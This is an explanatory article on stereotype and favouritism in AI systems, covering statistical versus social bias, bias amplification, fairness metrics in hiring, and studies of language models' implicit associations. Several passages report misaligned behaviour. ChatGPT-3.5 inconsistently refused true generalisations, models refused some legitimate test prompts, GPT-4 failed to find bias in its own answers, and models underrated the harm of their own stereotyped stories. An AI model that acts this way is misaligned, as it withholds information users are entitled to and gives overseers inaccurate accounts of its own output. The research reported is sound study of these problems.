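# Stereotype and Favouritism in AI Systems, and How They Affect the People Who Use Them

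## Two meanings of bias: statistical error and unfair treatment of people

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from records that people have made, such as web pages, captioned photographs, job applications and pay slips. These records contain patterns about social groups, and a system that learns them may describe, rank or serve people differently according to their sex, ethnicity, nationality, age or religion. The most familiar AI systems are now large language models (LLMs), which learn from text to predict and produce language and underlie chatbots and agents such as ChatGPT and Claude. Other systems label photographs or rank job applicants. The problem is usually called "bias", and it affects both the people a system describes or evaluates and the people who act on its answers.

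Bias can mean unfair treatment of people, but statisticians also use the word for a systematic gap between what a method estimates on average and the true value. A system can have either kind of bias without the other, and people arguing about AI often misunderstand each other because they have different kinds in mind.

### Error on average and unfair treatment

Write θ for the true value of some quantity and θ̂ for a method's estimate of it. The statistical bias of the method is

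bias(θ̂) = E[θ̂] − θ

where E[θ̂], the expected value, is the average that the method would give over a very large number of repetitions. Take a bathroom scale that reads 5 kg too low for everyone. A person who weighs 70 kg gets readings that average 65, so the bias is 65 − 70 = −5. Individual readings may also scatter around 65. Statisticians call the size of that scatter variance and treat it as a separate fault. The average squared error of the scale equals the bias squared plus the variance, so a scatter with a variance of 4 gives 25 + 4 = 29. A rival scale with no bias at all but a variance of 36 does worse on this measure, and for that reason statisticians sometimes prefer a biased method. Nothing in the definition refers to groups of people or to fairness.

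Social bias is an unjustified difference in how a system describes or treats people because of their group. A faulty scale has no social bias if it gives two people of the same weight the same reading, whatever their group.

A pay predictor can have no statistical bias and still treat people unfairly. Suppose a company's records show that women were paid 90 and men 100 for the same work, and the company builds a program that predicts pay from those records. The program predicts 90 for a woman and 100 for a man. Its expected estimate equals the recorded value for both, so it has no statistical bias relative to the records. The company then uses the program to set offers, and the next woman it hires is paid 90 for work that would earn a man 100.

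Whether a prediction is statistically biased depends on what counts as the true value. If θ is the pay in the records, the bias is zero. If θ is what the work is worth, and the work is worth 100, the same prediction for women has a bias of −10. Somebody has to choose the target before anyone can compute the error, and an accuracy score is no help in choosing it.

An error that is the same for everyone can still harm one group more than another when there is a cut-off. If an examiner marks everyone 5 points too low and the pass mark is 60, candidates who deserved 60 to 64 fail. If 20 in every 100 candidates from one region deserved marks in that range, compared with 10 in every 100 from another, the examiner wrongly fails twice the proportion of candidates from the first region.

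Social bias includes stereotypes and favouritism. A stereotype is a trait ascribed to a person because of the group they belong to, as when someone assumes that a woman in a hospital corridor is a nurse. Favouritism is treating one group or source better than another that merits the same treatment. The pay program favours men, and a model that scored an essay higher because another AI system had written it would be favouring a source. One can occur without the other. A tutoring chatbot that gives girls cooking examples and boys football examples relies on a stereotype, though its explanations may be equally good for both.

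### What makes a difference unfair

Researchers have not agreed on a definition much more specific than this. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, starts from a value-free one. Any system that turns inputs into outputs has prior tendencies, meaning the outputs it would tend to give before receiving a particular input. Resnik uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to compare the distribution of outputs when the input is ignored with the distribution when the input is known. The smaller the divergence, the more the system follows its prior tendencies and the more biased it is. Bias in this sense can be harmless, and learning is impossible without some of it.

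For harmful bias, Resnik instead compares a distribution that uses everything the system has picked up about the case with one that leaves out information it would be wrong to use, such as a person's ethnicity. If the outputs differ, the forbidden information affected the result. Resnik's formula takes the inverse of the divergence here as well, so the score would fall as the forbidden information mattered more. The plain divergence fits the stated idea better. Resnik leaves open the moral question of which information is forbidden.

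A similar, practical test is the paired audit, in which an auditor changes only a person's apparent group and compares the system's answers. For example, an auditor could send the pay program the same CV under a woman's name and a man's name, and would get back 90 for the woman and 100 for the man.

An older definition of bias includes unfairness. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. Neither the scale nor a single unlucky rejection meets this definition, because the scale is not unfair and the rejection is not systematic. Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted biases into three categories by origin, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science places at the point in the 1990s when the subject became an academic field. Preexisting bias comes from social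 institutions and practices, like the unequal pay in the company's records. Technical bias comes from technical constraints. For example, a screen with room for only ten applicants, listed alphabetically, favours people whose names come early in the alphabet. Emergent bias arises only in use, for instance when a hospital adopts a tool designed for a different population of patients. This last category matters especially for the people who rely on a system, because part of the problem lies in how they use it.

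Later writers sorted biases by the harm they do. A system causes a harm of allocation when it distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups, as the pay program does. A system causes a harm of representation when it shows some groups in a less favourable light, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist, as an image search does when it returns only men for "doctor".

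*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) used this division to sort 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty papers gave harms of allocation as a motive, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing them. Fifty gave stereotyping as a motive, and 58 proposed techniques to address it. Many researchers justified their work on stereotypes by pointing to unfair CV screening that could result, but did not measure it. About a third of the papers gave no moral reason for their concern and mainly discussed system performance.

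The survey also shows that researchers had used the same label, "racial bias", for word representations that place African American names nearer to unpleasant words, for sentiment scores that shift with the names in a sentence, and for filters that rate tweets in African American English as more offensive. The filters harm the people who write the text, while the other two harm the people it is about. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They also regard harms of representation as harms in themselves, even if nobody loses a job as a result. That seems right, but only a study of decisions can establish whether a stereotype in a system's output changes what somebody decides.

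### How a system can exaggerate its data

The systems described so far only copy their records, but a system's output can also be more skewed than the data or people it learned from. This is called bias amplification, and ordinary error-minimising can produce it without any ill intent.

If 70% of the nurses in a data set are women, a program that guesses each nurse's sex with no other information will be right 70% of the time if it always guesses "woman". If it instead guesses "woman" for a random 70% of nurses and "man" for the rest, it will correctly identify a woman in 49% of cases (0.7 × 0.7) and a man in 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so it will be right 58% of the time. For any majority share p, always guessing the majority is more accurate by (1 − p)(2p − 1), which is above zero whenever p is between one half and one. A program that learns only to avoid errors will therefore guess "woman" for every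 nurse, and all its mistakes will be about men.

The two meanings of bias overlap here. As an estimate of the share of nurses who are women, 100% has a statistical bias of 30 percentage points. The program reached that figure by making as few mistakes as it could about individual nurses.

Real systems usually have some evidence. If the photograph shows whether the nurse is a man or a woman in half of the cases, and the program guesses "woman" in the other half, its output is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 100% = 85% women. Programs that generate text have a related problem. A language model that gives "she" a probability of 0.7 and picks words at exactly the probabilities it learned will write "she" 70 times in 100. Operators often sharpen those probabilities to make the text more predictable. One common setting squares each probability and rescales, which raises the share of "she" to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09),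 or about 84%. A model that always picks the most likely word writes "she" every time.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, gave an early demonstration that an image-labelling model can exaggerate gender imbalances in its training data. They selected roughly 60,000 web photographs covering 212 activities that people do, labelled with the activity and the person performing it. For each activity they computed a bias score, the number of images with a woman (or a man) in the role divided by the number with either. They then trained a model to predict activity and person together and computed the same score on its predictions for new images. Women made up 66% of the people cooking in the training images and 84% in the predictions. The share of men among people serving fell from 40% to 12%, while their share among people "tuning" rose from 88% to 100%.

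The average effect was smaller than the cooking example suggests. Across activities, the skew grew by an average of 5 percentage points, and only 46% of activities showed any amplification. In a second collection, where the model labelled objects, the average increase was 3.6 points and 66% of objects showed amplification. The skew tended to grow more for activities and objects that were already more heavily skewed. The activity model was also weak, correctly identifying both the activity and a person or object in the scene for about 24% of images. A model that often fails to recognise what is in an image is more likely to rely on which things usually appear together. The size of the effect in 2017 therefore doesn't reliably indicate its size in a better model, though the mechanism is the same.

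Zhao and colleagues also tried to reduce the amplification by adjusting the predictions as a batch, so that the shares of men and women for each activity stayed within 5 percentage points of those in the training data. On test images, this cut the average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, and lowered accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point or less. But because the adjustment aimed to match the training data, even a perfect correction would still have left two women cooking for every man.

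Whether a language model's output counts as biased also depends on what it is compared with. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude received the prompt "Write a love story about a nurse", which doesn't specify the sex of the nurse or the partner. The paper would count either of two results as unbiased: a balance between the possibilities, or something close to the real workforce, in which about 87% of US nurses are women. A model that made 87% of its fictional nurses women would meet the second standard but not the first. The paper reports that implicit associations persist in Claude despite the training meant to align it with human values. The task matters as well as the standard. The main finding of *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male When Generating Media in Local Languages* (September 2026) is that a model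 may reproduce a country's actual gender pattern when asked about it and still depart from that pattern when it writes.

### Measuring unequal selection

The simplest check on a system that selects people is to compare the rates at which it selects members of each group. Demographic parity means that these rates are equal. Departures from it can be measured as the difference between the rates or as the ratio of one to the other.

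Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and a screening program shortlists 30 of the women and 45 of the men. The demographic parity difference is 30% − 45% = −15 percentage points, and the demographic parity ratio is 30 / 45 = 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The program would have had to shortlist at least 36 women to reach 0.8.

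Suppose that 40 of the women and 70 of the men have five years' experience in the trade. The program shortlists 60% of the experienced applicants, which makes 24 women and 42 men, and 10% of the others, which makes 6 women and 3 men. The totals are still 30 women and 45 men, but at each level of experience women and men have the same chance of being shortlisted. Conditional demographic parity requires equal rates among people with the same qualifications, so the program passes with a ratio of 1.0.

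Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, chose the conditional version for their study of a Danish recruitment platform. Their earlier interviews with job seekers, recruiters and company representatives had suggested it was relevant. It fits the common intuition that employers may prefer better-qualified applicants, but it takes the qualifications as given. If employers in the trade used to turn women away, the women's shorter experience is itself a product of discrimination, and conditioning on experience hides that. The unconditional measure is also flawed, since a firm could score a perfect 1.0 by shortlisting 45 men on merit and 45 women by lottery. With either measure, someone still has to judge which differences between applicants an employer may fairly use.

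Kaya and Bogers use the 80% rule only for illustration and warn that a US convention may not suit Europe. The rule's standing in the United States is now in doubt too. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal bodies adopted in 1978. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines' approach is inconsistent with Title VII, the employment part of the 1964 Civil Rights Act, and the federal personnel office dropped its references to them from 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its own proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review. The agency expects to take final action in November 2026, with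 the withdrawal taking effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

The statute would remain in force if the guidelines were withdrawn. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes that the Act's provisions on disparate impact still cover AI screening. A practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but shuts out one group more than another. According to Burrows, the legal test for such a practice is whether it measures what the job requires.

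### The defence that a stereotype may be accurate

Most US nurses are women, so a model that predicts a nurse will be a woman has learned something true. On this view, much of what critics call bias is knowledge, and a system that discarded it would make more mistakes, just as the proportional guesser was right 58% of the time when it could have been right 70% of the time. Some of the critics' own evidence supports the factual part of this claim. An influential 2017 paper by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, which Resnik quotes, found that text contains imprints of human bias. It described some of them as "simply veridical" because they matched the actual shares of men and women in different careers.

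Economists have a stronger version of the argument, which they call statistical discrimination. Suppose an employer gives a test that is only partly reliable, and applicants from group A average 60 while applicants from group B average 50. Because a high score is partly luck, the employer moves each person's score towards their group's average. If the correct weight for the applicant's own score is 0.6, an applicant from A who scores 70 gets an estimate of 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 60 = 66, and an applicant from B with the same score gets 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62. If the averages are right, these estimates have less error than any that ignore the group. But they also rank two people with identical results differently because of how other people in their groups scored.

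The applicant from B may be as able as the one from A, whatever the group averages are, but has no way to show it because the deduction applies at every score. Better evidence about the individual shrinks the deduction. With a test reliable enough to be given a weight of 0.9, the gap between the two applicants falls from 4 points to 1. An employer who uses the group average is therefore often avoiding paying for a better test, and applicants from B are rated lower as a result.

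Resnik makes the related point that a statement can be true and still be wrong to act on. Nurses are healthcare workers by definition. They also happen to be likely to wear blue at work, and anyone may use that fact to pick out a nurse. It also happens to be true that nurses are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, but a party guest who assumed that a woman in a dress, rather than a man in a suit, was a nurse would be behaving badly, even if the guess was more likely to be right. Initial training on text gives a language model no way to distinguish these three facts, because all three appear in the text as words that tend to occur together.

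Resnik concludes from this that harmful bias is inevitable in language models as developers now build them, and that later training on human ratings of the model's answers can only partly correct it. The premise is sound, but it doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Text also contains people's objections to stereotypes, and Resnik accepts that a model can describe the distinction and may respond in less biased ways when someone asks it directly. Researchers would need to test how much of that carries over into its other behaviour.

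The other reply to the defence concerns where the "facts" come from. The company's pay records are accurate, but they record that the company underpaid women. If the program's offers of 90 go into next year's records, the data for the next version will appear to confirm its prediction. Web text and photographs are less direct evidence, because they reflect what people chose to write about or photograph. A collection in which 66% of the people cooking are women does not show that women make up 66% of the people who cook. Even if the defence works for a system that reproduces a 70:30 split, it cannot extend to one that produces 100:0, because that output is less accurate than the data behind it.

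Systems can also err by withholding true statements about groups. The philosopher Tiffany Zhu studied how ChatGPT-3.5, an early version of the chatbot, handled generics, which are generalisations without a number or a word like "most", such as "immigrants work low-wage jobs". Philosophers and psychologists have argued that generics encourage stereotypes because they make a pattern sound like part of a group's nature. Zhu (2026) found that the chatbot hedged or refused generics inconsistently, including some that reflect well-documented social patterns, like the higher risk of attack for women who walk alone at night. In *How should AI talk about us?*, a university talk on the same work, Zhu used the question "Do immigrants hold lower-paying jobs?" and criticised answers that played down structural inequality. A reminder that everyone is different doesn't answer that question. Google's answers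 about nationalities pose the same difficulty.

Zhu examined four remedies, found serious drawbacks in each, and recommends that chatbots make such statements when they also clarify how far they apply. For example, "Immigrants in this country earn less on average, partly because employers discount foreign qualifications" gives the fact along with a cause that could change. Zhu's evidence comes from one old model, and newer ones may refuse less. A model that is cautious about direct questions may also be less cautious elsewhere. *Discourse Realization of Generics in Human and LLM-generated Texts* (2026) reports that language models' texts are more generic overall than people's.

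This is one reason to separate explicit bias, which appears in a model's direct answers, from implicit bias, which appears only in its associations or choices. A chatbot that declines to generalise about immigrants may still rank their applications lower. Resnik notes that a system's direct answers need not reflect the biases in its internal representations, so a refusal to generalise is weak evidence about its associations or choices.

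### Trust and reliance

Many organisations keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews the AI's output or makes the final decision after seeing it. Whether the system's bias affects the decision then depends on what that person does. In everyday speech, people also confuse trust with reliance. Trust is an attitude, how far a user believes a system is competent and fair, whereas reliance is behaviour, how far the user's decisions follow the system's output. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, but to measure reliance they have to compare the decisions people make with and without the output.

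Recruiters' opinions of a ranking program often differ from how much they rely on it. A recruiter with 200 CVs to read before noon may think poorly of the program and still take its top ten, while another may think highly of it and check every name. Kaya and Bogers review research that shows why neither opinion nor reliance can be inferred from the other. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux found that recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI, which might suggest that they would be cautious with AI. Dell'Acqua studied effort and performance and found a pattern called "falling asleep at the wheel", in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but performed worse than inexperienced ones with higher-quality AI.

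Opinions about fairness are attitudes, like trust, and they vary with the setting. In the same review, people who assessed hiring outcomes in one study thought AI was fairer than human decision-makers, while job applicants in another thought AI screening was less fair. Neither result measures how fair the systems were or how closely people followed their output.

Reliance on a program can be measured by how far a person's decision moves toward the program's. Suppose a recruiter working alone would choose a shortlist with 50% women, the program's list has 30%, and the recruiter's list after seeing it has 40%. The recruiter has moved 10 of a possible 20 percentage points, so the reliance is one half. It would still be one half if the recruiter later told an interviewer that the program shouldn't be trusted.

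## Tests of what a model associates with a group

Researchers test which traits, jobs or judgements a model links with a group, such as women, Muslims or older people. These tests don't require users or real decisions, so a small team can run tens of thousands of prompts on many models. Researchers still disagree about how well these links predict a model's decisions, such as whether a model that links women with weddings is more likely to turn a woman down for a job.

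### How a stereotype gets into a model

Stereotypes exist in text largely as patterns of words that appear together. If "nurse" often appears within a few words of "she", and "engineer" within a few words of "he", a program that counts neighbouring words will detect the difference, even if no author wrote that nursing is women's work.

Earlier language software stored such patterns in word embeddings. An embedding gives each word a vector, a list of numbers that a program calculates from the words around it. Words with similar neighbours get similar vectors, so "cat" is close to "dog", and "nurse" may be closer to "woman" than to "man". One widely used set, GloVe, has 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million words and comes from 840 billion words of web text. Compressing the counts of how often words appear together into 300 numbers per word makes the patterns stronger than they are in the raw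 counts.

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, argued that people should expect bias even from an unbiased algorithm, because "bias is the regularities discovered". *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) presented a method for tracing an embedding's bias to its sources in the training text.

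A large language model learns by predicting the next word. The training program gives it the start of a passage, compares the probabilities it produces with the word that follows, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word slightly more probable. If "her" follows "The nurse picked up" in 7 passages out of 10, the prediction with the least error is a probability of 0.7 for "her". The model also represents words as vectors that change with context, so "nurse" in a sentence about a man called Peter can have a different vector from "nurse" elsewhere.

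Developers then train the model on people's judgements of its answers. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare answers to the same prompt, and training makes the kind they prefer more probable. A rater will mark down the statement that women are bad at managing people, but has little reason to object to a story about a female nurse, and cannot tell from one story that the model makes nurses female nine times in ten. This training is therefore likely to remove offensive statements more thoroughly than the associations behind them.

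### The word-embedding association test

The tests come from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, a person sorts words as fast as possible by pressing one of two keys. In one round, men's names share a key with career words and women's names share the other with family words. In another round, the pairing is reversed. Most people are slower in the reversed round, and psychologists treat the delay as a measure of how strongly the person associates men with careers. Some take the delay as a sign of a hidden personal attitude, while others think it mainly reflects which things the person has often encountered together.

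In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced the delay with the closeness of word vectors. They measured closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a name w, a set A of career words and a set B of family words, the association is

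s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive value means that the name lies nearer to the career words. The test then compares a set X of men's names with a set Y of women's names:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the names

Suppose a very small embedding records only how often each word appears near "meeting" and near "kitchen". "Office" appears 10 times near "meeting" and never near "kitchen", while "home" appears 10 times near "kitchen" and never near "meeting". If "John" appears 4 times near "meeting" and 3 times near "kitchen", its vector has length √(16 + 9) = 5, and its cosine with "office" is (4 × 10 + 3 × 0) / (5 × 10) = 0.8.

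| Name | Near "meeting" | Near "kitchen" | Cosine with "office" | Cosine with "home" | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Paul | 24 | 7 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Amy | 3 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Lisa | 4 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The men's names average 0.44 and the women's 0. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.36, so d = 0.44 / 0.36 = 1.22, which psychologists would call a large effect. It could easily be chance, because two of the six ways to split four names into two pairs give a difference at least this big. Caliskan and colleagues used the same kind of reshuffling on much longer lists to calculate how likely chance was to produce their results.

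Caliskan and colleagues reproduced every human association they tested. With eight men's and eight women's names, the effect for career and family was 1.81, close to the maximum of 2. With pleasant and unpleasant words, the effect was 1.41 for European American and African American names and 1.50 for flowers and insects. Across 50 US occupations, the strength of the vectors' association between an occupation and women had a correlation of 0.90 with women's actual share of jobs in that occupation.

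These numbers cannot be compared directly with human scores. The embedding's score on the career test is about two and a half times the 0.72 found in about 39,000 people, but that does not make it two and a half times as biased as a person, because the human score is based on the spread between people and the embedding's on the spread between words. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues explain that the embedding test gives something like an average over everyone who wrote the text, and cannot show how those writers differed. The test also measures only relative association, so d can be large even when both sets of names lie nearer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, if one set lies nearer than the other.

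### Models that reject a stereotype and still use it

The 2017 test requires a model's vectors, which companies often keep secret. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, used only the text that models write. They first gave OpenAI's GPT-4 three standard tests of explicit bias and found little or no bias. One test asks questions that nobody could answer from the information given, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, had not worked hard enough to keep a job. On these questions, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

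Bai and colleagues gave eight models lists of words in random order and told them to write one of two group words after each. In one answer about school subjects, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" after five of seven sciences. The bias score adds these two shares and subtracts 1, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43 for this answer. An even split scores 0, and a completely stereotyped answer scores 1. GPT-4 scored 1 on a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, writing "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. Across the eight models, the team found biased associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested.

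Later training may explain why models show stereotypes in word lists more than in answers to direct questions. A direct question about whether women can manage people resembles the material that raters marked down, but a list of school subjects does not. The models refused none of the word lists, but they refused about a fifth of the related decision tasks, most often those about guilt and weapons. Larger models tended to show stronger associations. Bai and colleagues suggest that training may have erased some associations from the smaller models but not from the larger ones. This is only a hypothesis, because companies keep the workings of many of these models secret. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to look for bias in its own answers, it largely failed to find any.

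Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call reasoning. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word-list test on fifteen of the stereotypes, with and without reasoning. The average score of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 0.59 to 0.18 when they switched reasoning on. OpenAI's o3, which always reasons, scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for the company's GPT-4.1, which does not, though the two models may differ in other ways. Reasoning made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.52 and 0.49) or Llama 3.3 (0.46 both times).

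Apsel and Jones also tested words with no social meaning, such as "cause", which people rate as neutral but usually write next to bad things, and "restore", which they usually write next to good ones. Reasoning did not reduce these associations in any model, so it does not seem to weaken learned associations in general. More probably, writing out the steps brings in what the model learned about stereotypes in later training, which changes the answer but may not change the association. Apsel and Jones warn that a lower score could mean less bias or just a better result on this one task. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, tested ten models and found no significant reduction in implicit bias from step-by-step reasoning.

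### Counting the effort of a reversed pairing

A word list records only the model's choices. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) sought a measure closer to the delay that psychologists measure in people, so they counted the tokens (words and pieces of words) that a model generated before it answered.

In the career and family test, each prompt began by listing eight men's names, eight women's names, eight career words and eight family words. In half the prompts, Lee and Lai instructed the model always to put men with career and women with family, and in the other half to do the reverse. The model then received one name, such as "Steve", and had to reply with only "career" or "family". Lee and Lai used 20 wordings of the request for every name, for a total of 640 prompts in this test. They ran ten tests in all, with 12,920 prompts for each of five models.

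The instruction determines the right answer, so a model doesn't need its own associations to find it. If the model still generates more tokens when the instruction reverses the stereotype, something about the reversed pairing caused the increase. The table gives the average number of tokens per answer in the career and family test.

| Model | Men with career, women with family | Men with family, women with career | Change |
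|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 70 | 99 | +41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 177 | 209 | +18% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 94 | 108 | +16% |
| Qwen-3 8B (Alibaba) | 175 | 181 | +3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 280 | 213 | −24% |

Four models needed more tokens for the reversed pairing, and the same four did so in most of the other tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed fewer, both for that pairing and for pairing African American names with pleasant words. But like the other models, Claude used more tokens when it had to call insects pleasant and flowers unpleasant. It also used more when it had to pair old people's names with pleasant words. Claude therefore reversed the usual pattern mostly on race and gender, where developers have most reason to train a model to be careful.

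Lee and Lai think safety training probably explains the result, but their evidence is mixed and they leave the cause open. Bias was a topic in 88% of Claude's reasoning texts, compared with less than 4% for the other models whose reasoning they could read. About 16% of Claude's texts also named the test by its abbreviation, "IAT". But mentions of the IAT were nearly three times as common with the reversed pairing, where Claude wrote less.

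Lee and Lai left refusals out of their main comparison, but the models differed there too. Claude refused 21% of all prompts, and 84% of its refusals came when the prompt asked for the stereotyped pairing. o3-mini refused 6%, and 85% of those refusals were for the reversed pairing. Lee and Lai worry that o3-mini suppresses content that contradicts stereotypes. They may be right, but nearly all the refusals came in the tests on race, where the reversed instruction also told the model to label White people's names unpleasant, which may have triggered them.

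A high token count is decent evidence that a pairing conflicts with something the model has learned. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, found the same effect outside stereotypes: reasoning models form a preliminary guess as soon as they receive a question, and tend to reason at excessive length when later steps contradict it. This supports Lee and Lai's reading, but it also makes the extra tokens less worrying, since a model produces them for insects as well as for women. The extra tokens add delay and expense. Lee and Lai suggest they might also lead to worse answers for some people, but did not test this. The counts for o3-mini are also rough, because OpenAI reported them only in multiples of 64. All five models date from 2025 and have since been superseded, so we can't infer from Claude's 24% how a current Claude model would respond.

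### Stereotypes in stories

People ask chatbots to write more often than they ask them to sort names. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) examined 650,000 short stories by 23 recent models. Each prompt gave one fact about the main character, such as religion, age or income, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. The model had to invent everything else. Each model wrote 2,844 stories in each of ten languages, one for each combination of 79 facts and 36 situations. Native speakers translated the prompts by hand.

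Three language models then read every story and recorded 19 characteristics of the main character. The team looked for pairs that occurred together too often, using a ratio called lift:

lift = share of characters with trait b among those with fact a / share with trait b among all characters

If 10% of all characters work in finance but 30% of Jewish characters do, the lift is 3. Le Jeune and colleagues found 1,580 pairs that had a lift of at least 2 and were unlikely to be due to chance. The method doesn't require a list of stereotypes in advance, so it can find ones that the researchers did not expect. It also finds harmless patterns, such as old people being retired.

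To separate harmful associations from harmless ones, the team asked 247 people in the UK whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype. About eight people rated each one on a five-point scale, and the team counted it as harmful if the median rating was 4 or more. Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, along with about 200 harmless ones each. All 23 models linked non-binary characters with the arts, and 12 linked Jewish characters with finance. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, which suggests that they come from shared training text or similar later training. Larger and more capable models did no better. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, scores 99.7% on the question-answering test of explicit bias on which GPT-4 had scored almost perfectly.

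Instructions that forbade stereotypical depictions reduced the number of harmful associations, but instructions that encouraged diverse and inclusive characters did no better than giving no instruction.

The language of the prompt changed which stereotypes appeared. About half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages, so a developer who tests a model only in English will miss many of them. In English, models often described Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. A link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages tied to developing countries. French, Italian and Dutch shared many harmful associations, although Dutch belongs to a different language family, so a shared region seems to matter more than shared grammar. A few associations, such as one between women and office support work, appeared in all ten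 languages. Models also tended to produce more harmful associations about groups that are protected minorities where the language is spoken.

Le Jeune and colleagues then asked the 23 models to rate the same associations for harm. The models' average ratings agreed moderately well with people's, with a rank correlation of 0.62. Models rated stereotypes about gender as more harmful than people did, and those about religion, immigration, age, education, employment and income as less harmful. The gaps were small, at most about 0.3 of a point, but they appeared across providers. Education, employment and income were also among the subjects with the most harmful associations, so a developer who uses a model to check its own stories would get ratings that understate the harm on some of the subjects that most need checking.

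Nine in ten of the human raters were White and all lived in one country, so they may not have recognised an insult that is obvious in Hindi or Arabic. The counts for other languages are therefore probably too low. The counts also give every association the same weight, so 45 associations are not necessarily twice as bad as 22.

A Jewish banker is an ordinary character in any one story, and the stereotype is visible only in how often such characters appear across hundreds of stories. A user who asks for one story will not see it, but a publisher or school that generates thousands might reproduce it on a large scale. The stories are direct evidence of this representational harm, but much weaker evidence of how the same model would treat a Jewish customer who asked for a loan.

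### Asking a model what society believes

A model trained to reject stereotypes gives low ratings to nearly all of them, which makes differences hard to measure. In *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions*, Zhou (2026) therefore changed the prompt from asking how plausible a stereotype was to asking how many people in society held it. In a pilot, this reduced the share of ratings that were 1 or 2 out of 5 from 80% to 47%.

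The study covers six models that work in Chinese, five of them Chinese and the sixth OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Zhou finished testing in July 2026. Zhou wrote 73 stereotypes about gender, region and occupation, each in three versions: the original in formal Chinese, the same claim about a comparison group, and a rewrite of the original in the style of social media, with slang, emoji or sarcasm. If a model answers 4 for the original and 2 for the comparison group, the difference is 2.

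All six models estimated that more people held the stereotype about the original group. The average difference ranged from 0.84 for MiMo-V2.5 to 2.08 for Qwen3.7-Max. Slang and emoji lowered the estimates in five of the six models, by 0.31 to 0.69, although the claim was the same. Sarcasm lowered them further in most models, by up to 1.56.

A high estimate may be accurate. If many people in China do hold a prejudice against a region, a model that gives a low estimate understates discrimination. Zhou had no survey of real opinion for comparison, so the study doesn't show whether high estimates reflect real prejudice or exaggerate it. It is also unclear why the estimates fell for slang. Informal language may mark a statement as biased, or it may make the source look less reliable.

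Answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. Zhou asked one model about 15 of the stereotypes in three ways: how many people hold the view, how prevalent it is in public discussion, and whether most people endorse it. The rank correlations between the answers were only 0.18 to 0.47, so a stereotype that ranked high under one wording often did not rank high under another.

### Why one bias score misleads

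Zhou advises against combining the three measures into one score. The results support this, because which of two models looks less biased can depend on the measure. GPT-5.5 had the second-largest difference between groups but was among the models least affected by slang and emoji. MiMo-V2.5 had the smallest difference between groups but was more affected by slang and emoji than GPT-5.5.

Averages can also hide effects that cancel out. In Lee and Lai's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed strong reversals on gender and an ordinary stereotyped result on age, but the mean of its ten effects is about −0.26, which looks like a mild tendency against stereotypes. A model can even score a perfect 0 on the word-list test without treating the two names equally. Under the scoring that Apsel and Jones describe, a model that wrote "Ben" after every career and family word would pair 0/7 family words with "Julia"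 and 7/7 career words with "Ben", for a score of 0 + 1 − 1 = 0.

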